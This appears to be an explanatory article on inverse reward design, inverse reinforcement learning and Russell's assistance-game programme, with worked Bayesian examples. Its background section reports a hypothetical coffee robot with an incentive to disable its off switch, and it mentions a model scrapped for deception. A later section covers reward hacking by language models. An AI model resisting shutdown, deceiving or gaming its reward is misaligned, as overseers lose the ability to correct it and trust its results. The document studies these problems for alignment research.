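# Inverse reward design and inferring what people want from their choices and their inaction

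## Background: machines that do not know the objective

Inverse reward design is a method for working out what a person wants from the objective she has written for a machine. The machine treats the written objective as imperfect evidence of her wishes, because people forget things when they write objectives. The method belongs to a research programme that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have pursued since the mid-2010s. They propose that a capable machine should begin unsure of what people want, rather than with a fixed objective. It should learn from what people do, including the objectives they write, the choices they make and, less obviously, the times they could have stepped in but did not.

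### The standard model

In most work in artificial intelligence, a person states an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this the standard model and traces it to a definition of human intelligence, in which a person is intelligent to the extent that her actions are likely to achieve her objectives. The field applied this definition to machines, but machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Similarly, control engineers minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise a loss function.

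Suppose a household robot has to clear a kitchen table with four glasses and a pile of papers on it. The robot needs a world model, which describes the possible states (where each glass is, whether it is whole), the available actions, and what each action leads to. In this world model, a tray of four glasses falls one time in ten and a tray of two never falls. The world model does not include whether a broken glass is bad, so the robot also needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or course of action. The owner writes one that gives 4 points for getting all the glasses into the dishwasher and subtracts 6 points for dropping the tray and half a point for a second trip.

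A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. The sequence of states and actions that it then passes through is a trajectory: full table, first tray, half-empty table, second tray, clear table. Since a policy can lead to more than one trajectory, the robot compares policies by expected value, which is the reward of each possible trajectory multiplied by its probability, all added up:

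expected value of a policy = Σ (probability of trajectory) × (reward of trajectory)

Carrying everything at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3. Two trips give 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for certain, so the robot makes two trips. Antoine Arnauld proposed a version of this expected-value rule in 1662.

The owner wants a clear table, so her reward function also gives 4 points for putting the pile of papers in the recycling. She was thinking of old newspapers and forgot that her tax return was in the pile. Her reward function is a proxy reward. The robot never receives the true reward, which would capture what she actually wants, so it recycles the tax return even though it makes no error in its calculations.

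King Midas made the same mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He got exactly that, and lost his food, his drink and his family. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned engineers in 1960 that we had better be sure about "the purpose put into the machine" if we cannot easily interfere once it is running. Leaving something out of that purpose does more harm when the machine is more capable. *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides by Russell (2019), describes a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its own off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

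Russell's main real-life example is social media, where algorithms can maximise clicks by making users more predictable as well as by showing them what they like. In *Human Compatible* he blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. His later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* claims only that it may be contributing to polarisation, which is easier to defend. The incentive to make users more predictable follows from the objective of maximising clicks, but the size of the political effect is an empirical question.

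The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Russell agrees that pursuing a goal while ignoring obvious human displeasure looks stupid, but he replies that it looks stupid to us because we care about other people's preferences and are aware that we do not know all of them. Nothing in the standard model makes a machine care about a goal that nobody gave it, however well it understands that people have such goals. Pinker's argument therefore describes what designers should build better than it describes what the standard model produces.

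### Three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out the alternative as three principles. Russell intends them for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to obey.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." It puts no value on its own survival, except where losing the robot would cost or upset somebody.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." A robot that is certain of its objective has no use for an owner shouting at it to stop. A robot that is uncertain can learn something from the shouting.
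3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The preferences are in people, the machine cannot look inside them, and so it has to go by what they do.

Russell uses "preferences" in a very broad sense. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, you would prefer the life you would rather live, and your comparison could include everything you might care about, however far in the future. He chose "preferences" over "values" because "values" suggests moral views, and he does not plan to install a moral code in machines. He wants a machine to learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer.

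In an earlier version of the principles, on slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) wrote "human values" and called behaviour the "best source" of information about them. In the book, he defends the stronger word "ultimate" by arguing that if a preference would affect no choice a person might make, actual or hypothetical, it is probably meaningless to say that she has it. Including hypothetical choices makes this argument much easier to accept, but a machine observes only actual choices and has to guess at the rest.

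"Behaviour" is also meant broadly. *Human Compatible* includes books, broadcasts and the Sumerian records of copper traded for barley. It also includes the way people have arranged the world. For example, a visitor to an empty house could learn something about the occupants' preferences from a vase in the middle of the table, where nobody will knock it off. In *If We Succeed*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) writes that evidence about preferences comes from human behaviour "broadly construed", and he lists inaction second, after choices and before commands and requests.

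Inaction can also be evidence of what a person wants. An owner who stays in her chair while a robot clears the table has made a choice, because her choice set (the options open to her) included getting up. Working out how much that choice reveals is much harder than recognizing it as one, and requires some probability theory.

### Learning the reward by Bayes' rule

In the papers example, the robot now has two hypotheses about the true reward instead of a fixed reward for recycling. If the papers are rubbish, recycling them is worth 4. If the owner needs them, recycling them is worth −16. Leaving them on the table is worth 0 either way. The robot's prior, the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before seeing any evidence, is 0.9 for rubbish and 0.1 for needed. The expected value of recycling is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2, which is greater than 0, so the robot recycles the papers.

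So far, the robot's uncertainty has made no difference, because a robot with a fixed reward of 2 for recycling would have done the same thing. As Russell concedes in *If We Succeed*, when nothing more can be learned about the objective, a machine can average over the possibilities and treat the average as a definite objective. The new model differs from the old only when the machine can still get more evidence about the objective.

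Suppose it does. Before the robot reaches the table, the owner lifts the papers, wipes underneath, and puts them back. The robot's model of her includes a guess at how likely this was under each hypothesis: 0.8 if she needs the papers, and 0.2 if they are rubbish, since she would probably have thrown them out while she was at it. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence:

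P(needed | put back) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The papers are still probably rubbish, but the expected value of recycling them has dropped to about −2.2, so the robot leaves them where they are.

The robot would also have done better on average to wait for this evidence, even without knowing what it would show. With probability 0.26 the owner puts the papers back, the robot leaves them, and the score is 0. With probability 0.74 she does not, the chance that she needs them falls below 3 per cent, and recycling is worth about 3.5. Waiting therefore has an expected value of about 2.6, against 2 for acting at once, so it is better as long as the delay itself lowers the score by less than the difference. Russell has this in mind when he says that the two models differ in the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are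 running.

The observation changes the robot's belief only through the likelihoods, which come from a model of the owner. The same act can therefore support different conclusions about different owners. If she always puts things back where she found them, what the robot saw is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the posterior stays at 0.1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the owner wants the papers kept in their present order, but the robot's prior gives that possibility zero probability, the robot can't learn it by watching. Russell's formal results guarantee that a robot that solves the problem correctly has non-negative value to the person it assists, but only under assumptions about which rewards the prior covers and how biased the prior is.

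### From 1998 to 2019

The oldest part of the programme is Russell's three-page conference paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). It posed the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

The connection with the control of advanced AI came much later. Russell told Quanta Magazine that in 2014 he realized the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. That left the question of how a machine could know what makes that experience good. Some months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he saw that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use some form of inverse reinforcement learning to find out.

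In 2016 Stuart Russell and a group of other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That same year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. They called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Papers on inverse reward design and the off-switch game, which models whether a machine would let a person stop it, came out in 2017. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues showed how a machine might infer preferences from the state in which it finds the world, and Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied people who are still discovering their own preferences.

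Building working systems from the theory has been slower. In a July 2024 conference talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell reported an assistant in the video game Minecraft that works out what a player is building and helps as she goes. He called this exciting but said the approach was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. In his view, developers of language models had meanwhile added a second mistake to the first. They train the models to imitate people, who act on goals, so the models are likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for themselves.

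### Russell's regret about "alignment"

In an October 2026 interview, Russell said he regretted having used the word "alignment" for this problem. The interview followed OpenAI's decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, as reported in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a longer account of the interview in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell dates his first use of the term to 2014. He regrets it because people have concluded that the only solution is a machine perfectly aligned with humans, one that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He considers that unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

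Russell's position has hardly changed, though out of context this might look like giving up on his own programme, especially since he used to describe it with the same word. His January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, put inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version under the heading "Value alignment". *Human Compatible* already held that machines will inevitably be uncertain about human objectives, if only because people are uncertain about them too, and that this uncertainty is an advantage. A machine that took its knowledge of the objective to be complete would be back in the standard model, with no reason to ask questions or accept correction. That would do no harm if the machine were right about everything, but Wiener worried about a machine that is certain and wrong, and the machine itself could not tell which case it was in.

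A difficulty remains, because learning reduces the robot's uncertainty. If the owner keeps rescuing her papers, the robot's posterior approaches 1, and it will soon have nothing left to ask about them. Russell thinks uncertainty about the wider objective persists because people behave so irrationally that their preferences may be very hard to infer from their behaviour, and because those preferences change over a lifetime and sometimes within an afternoon. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine will ever know the whole objective, and also to doubt what it infers along the way.

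## How a choice becomes evidence

The likelihoods the robot used when its owner put the papers back were guesses. A machine that interprets much of what people do needs a rule for calculating likelihoods for any choice a person might make. Researchers developed one while working on inverse reinforcement learning.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that an expert behaves optimally in a known model of the world, and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. An answer could help a machine learn a skill by watching, or help a scientist work out what a natural system is optimising. The problem is easier when the machine knows what the expert would do in every state, but more realistically it has seen only some of the expert's trajectories.

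In both versions, far too many reward functions fit. The simplest is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. If some other reward function fits, doubling all its values gives another that fits just as well. The expert's reasons may also be unclear. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a world of four states in which the expert keeps returning to one state, and chance sometimes moves him from there to either of two others. He may value the state he returns to, or he may go there hoping to reach one of those two.

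Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the expert's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that rewards must be capped, because otherwise doubling them would always widen the margin. The widest-margin rule excludes the all-zero function, whose margin is zero. But nothing in the expert's behaviour supports the rule, and people often do things they only slightly prefer to the alternatives.

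Watching the expert for longer in the same world does not solve the problem. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. But they proved that if an agent chooses with some randomness, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. For example, if a person takes a two-second detour around a rug but refuses a twenty-second one, the two choices bound how much she minds treading on it.

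### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir gave up on finding a single answer. In their method the machine starts with a prior over reward functions and treats each of the expert's actions as evidence. They also dropped the assumption that the expert is infallible. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the expert can expect if he takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The likelihood of the action is then

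P(a in state s | reward function) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are scaled so that the probabilities of all the available actions add up to 1. The number α represents how well the expert is assumed to choose. Better actions are more likely, and bad ones are possible but rare.

This deals with the all-zero reward function without any special rule. If nothing mattered to the expert, he would be equally likely to take any action. If he chose between two options ten times, the probability that he would pick the one leading towards a particular door every time would be 1 in 1,024. A reward function that puts something good behind that door makes those choices much more likely, so Bayes' rule shifts probability towards it.

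The prior matters too, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend different priors for different tasks. If most states probably don't matter, the prior should concentrate rewards near zero. If the expert is heading for a goal, the prior should allow for a few very high rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert is optimal and the machine knows the expert's whole policy, Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward function under a prior concentrated near zero, which makes it a special case of their own. They also proved that a machine that has to act on what it knows does best by following the optimal policy for the posterior-weighted average of the possible reward functions. Russell concedes that this averaging is enough when nothing more can be learned.

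The Bayesian method came much closer to the true rewards than the older one in simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with nearly optimal simulated experts. The researchers could check the answers because they wrote the reward function themselves.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula in a different way. They described each trajectory by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed its reward was a weighted sum of those features. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same average features as the observed ones. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. Under this distribution, the probability of a trajectory is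 proportional to the exponential of its reward.

The two formulas can give different probabilities for the same person's choices. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the machine models the driver one action at a time, it counts two options at A, so it gives the separate road a probability of 50 per cent and each of the others 25 per cent. On the return trip, three separate roads leave B, so each gets a third. The model of Ziebart and colleagues compares whole trajectories, so each road gets a third in both directions.

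They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. After learning the weights from a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance of the real one, against 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest road. The gains in prediction are modest, and a reward function can predict a driver's route without describing what she wants. If drivers avoid a street because of roadworks, for instance, a model with no feature for roadworks may fit their routes by changing the weight on the number of lanes.

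### Choice set, grounding and beta

By the late 2010s, researchers had separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and pushes on a robot's arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of them. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice that roughly maximises the person's true reward, often from options that nobody has listed:

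P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose from her choice set C. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C, including c. The hypothesis about her true reward is r, which assigns a number to each trajectory of the robot.

ψ (psi) stands for the grounding, which translates each option into a trajectory, meaning what the robot would do. The formula includes it because a reward function can score trajectories but not a shove or a sentence. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the machine uses their expected reward.

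The last symbol, β (beta), measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. At moderate values she is noisily rational, meaning she errs mostly when the options are close in value.

The formula gives the likelihood, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) / Σ P(c | r′, C) × P(r′)

P(r) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses r′ that the robot considers.

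Suppose a robot watches a person walk around a rug instead of across it. The robot assigns a prior of 0.5 to the hypothesis that she cares about the rug and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she does not. If she cares, going around is worth 2 more to her than crossing. If she does not, crossing is worth 1 more, because it is shorter. With β = 1, the probability that she goes around is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) ≈ 0.88 if she cares and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27 if she does not. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that she cares is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

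| β | Goes around if she cares | Goes around if she does not | Posterior that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | more than 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

From the same walk, the robot can infer nothing if she moves at random, but it can be almost certain what she wants if she chooses carefully. Because β multiplies the reward in this formula, the robot cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing using her choices alone.

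Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from maximum entropy, assuming only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some distance of the best. A larger distance means a smaller β. The derivation makes the exponential a reasonable default, but it does not show that people actually err in this pattern.

A mistake about the choice set can distort the inference more than a mistake about β. Suppose chairs were blocking the way across the rug. The person had to go around, so the likelihood is 1 under both hypotheses and the posterior stays at 0.5. A robot that overlooked the chairs and used β = 5 would assign a 99 per cent probability to her caring about the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may get the options wrong when nobody has listed them.

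Even when nothing is blocked, the result depends on how the robot counts the options. If it treats going around on the left and going around on the right as two options, each with the same value as before, the posterior at β = 1 falls from 0.77 to 0.69, because a person who does not care now has two ways of going around by accident.

If she walks around the rug a second time, the robot multiplies the likelihoods, and the posterior rises from 0.77 to 0.91. Multiplying them is valid only if the two walks are independent given the reward. If she repeated the route out of habit, the robot has counted the same evidence twice.

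### Comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and language

Jeon and colleagues use a small grid with a rug in it to show what different kinds of behaviour reveal. Each reward function has three weights, one each for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. They set β to infinity, so each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

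In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one. Suppose both end at the goal but only one crosses the rug, and she picks the one that doesn't. Her choice rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both trajectories reach it.

In a demonstration, she shows the robot the route herself, and the formula treats that route as her choice from all possible routes. Some of the routes she didn't choose never reach the goal, so the robot can rule out reward functions under which reaching the goal is bad. Others touch the edge of the rug, so it can also rule out reward functions under which getting the rug dirty is good. The robot learns more from the demonstration than from the comparison because she chose the route over more alternatives. But the person who picked between two trajectories had seen both, whereas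 nobody considers every route across a room before setting off.

When a person physically corrects a robot by pushing its arm away from the rug, she moves it at only one moment. The grounding has to turn that push into the whole trajectory she was asking for. Jeon and colleagues do this by smoothly bending the rest of the planned path to follow the push while keeping its two ends in place. The choice set contains every push she could have given. Her correction rules out much the same reward functions as a demonstration would, except that it reveals nothing about the goal, since every bent path still ends there.

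An instruction is a choice among the things a person could have said. The robot interprets "Avoid the rug" as all the trajectories that keep off the rug, each equally likely. It then compares their average reward with the average for other instructions. In the grid, the robot learns about as much from this as from the correction. Treating an instruction as a choice also helps with loopholes. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by standing still. But if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so, so her choice of instruction is evidence that she wants it to move.

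Experiments have found that people praise or scold a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected. The robot therefore learns from a scolding that the person would have preferred the trajectory she expected over the one it took. The same approach applies to the reward functions that designers write, to a press of the off switch and to the state in which people leave a room.

The robot can also choose which kind of evidence to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. When people can choose how to respond, that choice, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, is also evidence. If someone switches a robot off instead of nudging its arm, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough.

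### The same formula in language models

Developers of language models use comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives a score to any prompt and response. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the standard form of the likelihood:

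P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. This is the formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β set to 1. People should choose a response that scores 2 points more than the other 88 per cent of the time, just as a person who cares about the rug should walk around it 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

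The formula is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing each response is exactly the one given by the formula above.

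Once the reward model is trained, developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar count both as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer an objective from human choices. They also explain that developers rely so much on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

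Comparisons still leave the reward function ambiguous. The likelihood depends only on differences in score, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the reward function unique. Disagreement between people is harder to handle, because a single reward model treats their different choices as noise, although they may want different things.

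Developers also use demonstrations, which are answers written by experts. They usually train the model to reproduce these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. To infer a reward from the answers, a machine has to treat each one as a choice from a known set of options. Zeng and colleagues call this assumption a limitation, and it is a strong assumption when the options include every text the expert might have written.

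### What researchers have done with it since 2025

Even so, several groups have recently tried to learn more from demonstrations by inferring a reward from them. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore recover a reward for each word or piece of a word from the tuned model.

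*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used the idea to teach models to reason. One language model plays two roles. It writes an answer to a question, and then, as a critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The critic earns reward for identifying it correctly, and the writer earns reward for fooling the critic. On a task of combining four numbers to make 24, this raised accuracy to 54.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Training with a program that checks the answers reached 57.7 per cent. The gap between training with and without a checker was wider in general mathematics, where the largest model scored 66.2 per cent with one and 57.5 per cent without.

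The method is most useful where there is no way to check answers directly. With it, the largest model's poems beat the expert's 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning, though the judge was another language model, GPT-5. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to the reasoning steps themselves, and reuses the learned reward to rank answers and find where an argument went wrong.

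A critic of this kind is hard to inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) limited the reward to eight features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the mix of topics. Their method looks for the combination of features that best separates expert answers from the model's own, then rewards the model for answering more like the expert. They learned one reward for adult users and another for children.

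After fine-tuning alone, the model beat its original version in 79.0 per cent of comparisons that had a winner. Adding the inferred reward raised this win rate to 85.8 per cent, while training the fine-tuned model to maximise helpfulness and harmlessness directly lowered it to 73.8 per cent. The experts evidently balanced these qualities in a way that maximising both did not capture.

However, the "experts" in this experiment were GPT-5.1, and a Gemini model judged the results. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover what makes one model's answers different from another's, but weaker evidence about what adults and children want. Both groups also used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

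Other researchers have applied the method to language models themselves, to find out what training has taught them to pursue. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and inferred a reward function that would explain the change. The inferred reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward used in training. They then broke the inferred reward down into features and looked for those that contributed to reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for example by writing very long responses.

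Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that degeneracy is a problem here too, because several reward functions can produce the same model. They settle for one that explains the change in behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead follows Ramachandran and Amir in keeping a probability distribution over the objectives a model may have, so an auditor can see where the evidence is insufficient to identify the objective.

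Language models can also infer a reward function from behavior. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues at Apple (2025) had a language model propose reward functions as code and refine them until they explained an expert's trajectories. The tasks included simulated robots and Android phones. A person can read and check the resulting reward function line by line.

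## Inverse reward design: reading a written objective as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also making a choice, since she could have written many others. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on inverse reward design as a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an example on the podcast AXRP. A company wants to sell robots that tidy living rooms. It fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them, before it goes to work in real homes. The resulting reward function is good evidence of how the robot should behave in rooms like those in the warehouse, but hardly any evidence of how it should behave around an aquarium if none of those rooms had one.

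*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to keep writing reward functions instead of teaching by demonstration, even if robots should not take those functions literally. Nobody can demonstrate a task on a seven-jointed robot arm by controlling each motor directly. And if a person's clumsy demonstration is not the best behaviour under any reward function, a robot that infers her reward will never copy it. With a written reward function, the robot works out the movements itself, and there is always some reward under which they are best.

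### The reward design problem and its inverse

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those two terrains, but the robot then comes across lava.

Alice faced a reward design problem. She had a true reward in mind, but only as an intuition. She also had a world model of the place where she expected the robot to work, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and an idea of how the robot would behave under each. She had to find the proxy that would make the robot's behaviour score best on the true reward. Satinder Singh and colleagues, who posed this problem in 2010, were interested in robots of limited ability, which can do better with a reward function other than the true one.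 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer is limited.

In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer the true reward from the proxy that Alice wrote. It knows everything else about her task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy's resulting behaviour in the training world scores under the true reward, the more likely Alice is to write that proxy. They assume nothing about how well it works anywhere else.

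To turn this into a formula, they take each reward function to be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps or the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The likelihood of a proxy is then

P(proxy | w, training world) = exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a hypothesis about the true weights, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals when the robot follows the proxy in the training world. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives w·φ̃, the true reward that the proxy would earn there. This is the noisily rational rule again, with the proxies as Alice's options. Each proxy stands for the behaviour it produces in the training world, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The normalising constant, Z(w), adds up exp(β × w·φ̃) over every proxy she could have written.

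### What it means to leave out lava

Suppose the robot considers three possible true weights for a lava cell, −10, 0 and +10, and starts by giving each a probability of one third. If the training world has no lava, the robot crosses none there under any proxy, so the likelihood is the same for all three weights and their probabilities don't change.

The same proxy would have been strong evidence if the training world had contained lava. Say that a 4-step route to the target crosses one lava cell, a 6-step route avoids it, and each step costs 1. Alice can write a proxy that ignores lava, which sends the robot along the short route, or one that penalises it, which sends the robot around. If lava is really worth −10, the short route is worth −14 and the long one −6. With β = 1, she would then write the proxy that ignores lava only about one time in 3,000. Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

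| What Alice wrote, and where | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores lava, no lava in training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ignores lava, lava on the short route | less than 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Penalises lava, lava on the short route | 0.89 | 0.11 | less than 0.001 |

People interpret each other's words in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, you infer that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Recent models of it start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. The speaker chooses her words for that listener, and the real listener infers what she meant from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the speaker to the reward designer. Alice writes her objective for an imaginary robot that will maximise whatever she writes, and the real robot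 infers what she wanted from what she wrote.

Their assumption also makes the robot discard some useful evidence. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the training world, the robot treats them as equally likely, whichever one Alice wrote. It would therefore ignore an explicit penalty for lava if the training world had no lava. But a designer who penalises something she does not expect the robot to meet probably wants the robot to avoid it.

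### Two ways to approximate the posterior

In the example, Alice had two proxies to choose from, so Z(w) was easy to calculate. Usually she could write any list of weights, so Z(w) is a sum over infinitely many proxies, and for each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under that proxy. The robot can't leave Z(w) out, because then it would favour whichever hypothesis gave the most reward to everything that happens in the training world.

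Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a limited number of proxies at random, works out its behaviour under each, and adds up the results:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β × w·φᵢ)

Each φᵢ lists the feature totals for one of the randomly drawn proxies, and the robot needs to calculate these totals only once. The first term covers the case where the designer wrote down the true weights w. Including it improved the results, probably because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often makes up most of the total, and no other term is larger than this one, which uses the best behaviour under w. (The formula is the corrected version from Hadfield-Menell's thesis.)

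The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the trajectories ξ that are possible in the training world:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues gives to a trajectory with feature totals φ̃. Raising it to the power β is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods of β separate demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would have done in the training world under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better it assumes she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts. This approximation works because the robot uses the proxy only as evidence of which behaviour is good in the training world.

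### Planning when the reward is uncertain

The robot must now use its posterior to decide how to act. Suppose it trained in a world without lava, then meets lava for the first time and has the same two routes to choose from.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| 6 steps, around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

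If the robot plans on the average reward, it treats lava as harmless, because the average lava weight is 0. It then crosses the lava, because −4 is better than −6. If it plans for the worst case, it goes around, because −6 is better than −14.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning, a form of risk-averse planning. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior, scores each route by its lowest reward under any of them, and looks for the route with the highest score. Sampling more functions makes the robot more cautious, since a larger sample is likely to include a more extreme one.

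Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions, one in which the robot scores the whole route with a single reward function and one in which it picks the worst reward function separately for each step. The second version is more cautious, and it kept the robot out of lava more reliably. They think this is because the robot's sample of reward functions is small. Scoring a whole route requires one reward function in the sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, while scoring step by step requires only one pessimistic reward function for each kind.

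### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding an arbitrary constant to the value of every route under one hypothesis can change a worst-case planner's choice, but not the choice of a planner that averages. If we subtract 20 from every route's value under the hypothesis that lava is worth +10, the lava route is worth −14 and the safe route −26. The lava route is still better by 12, so Alice's choices can't distinguish this version of the hypothesis from the original. But the worst case for the safe route has dropped to −26, while the worst case for the lava route is still −14, so the robot now crosses the lava.

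Hadfield-Menell explains that a perfect inference method would include every version of each hypothesis, and the constants that distinguish those versions would cancel out. In practice, the robot has a limited sample of hypotheses with arbitrary constants, so it needs a common reference point. It chooses one and subtracts that point's value under each hypothesis from all the other values under the same hypothesis.

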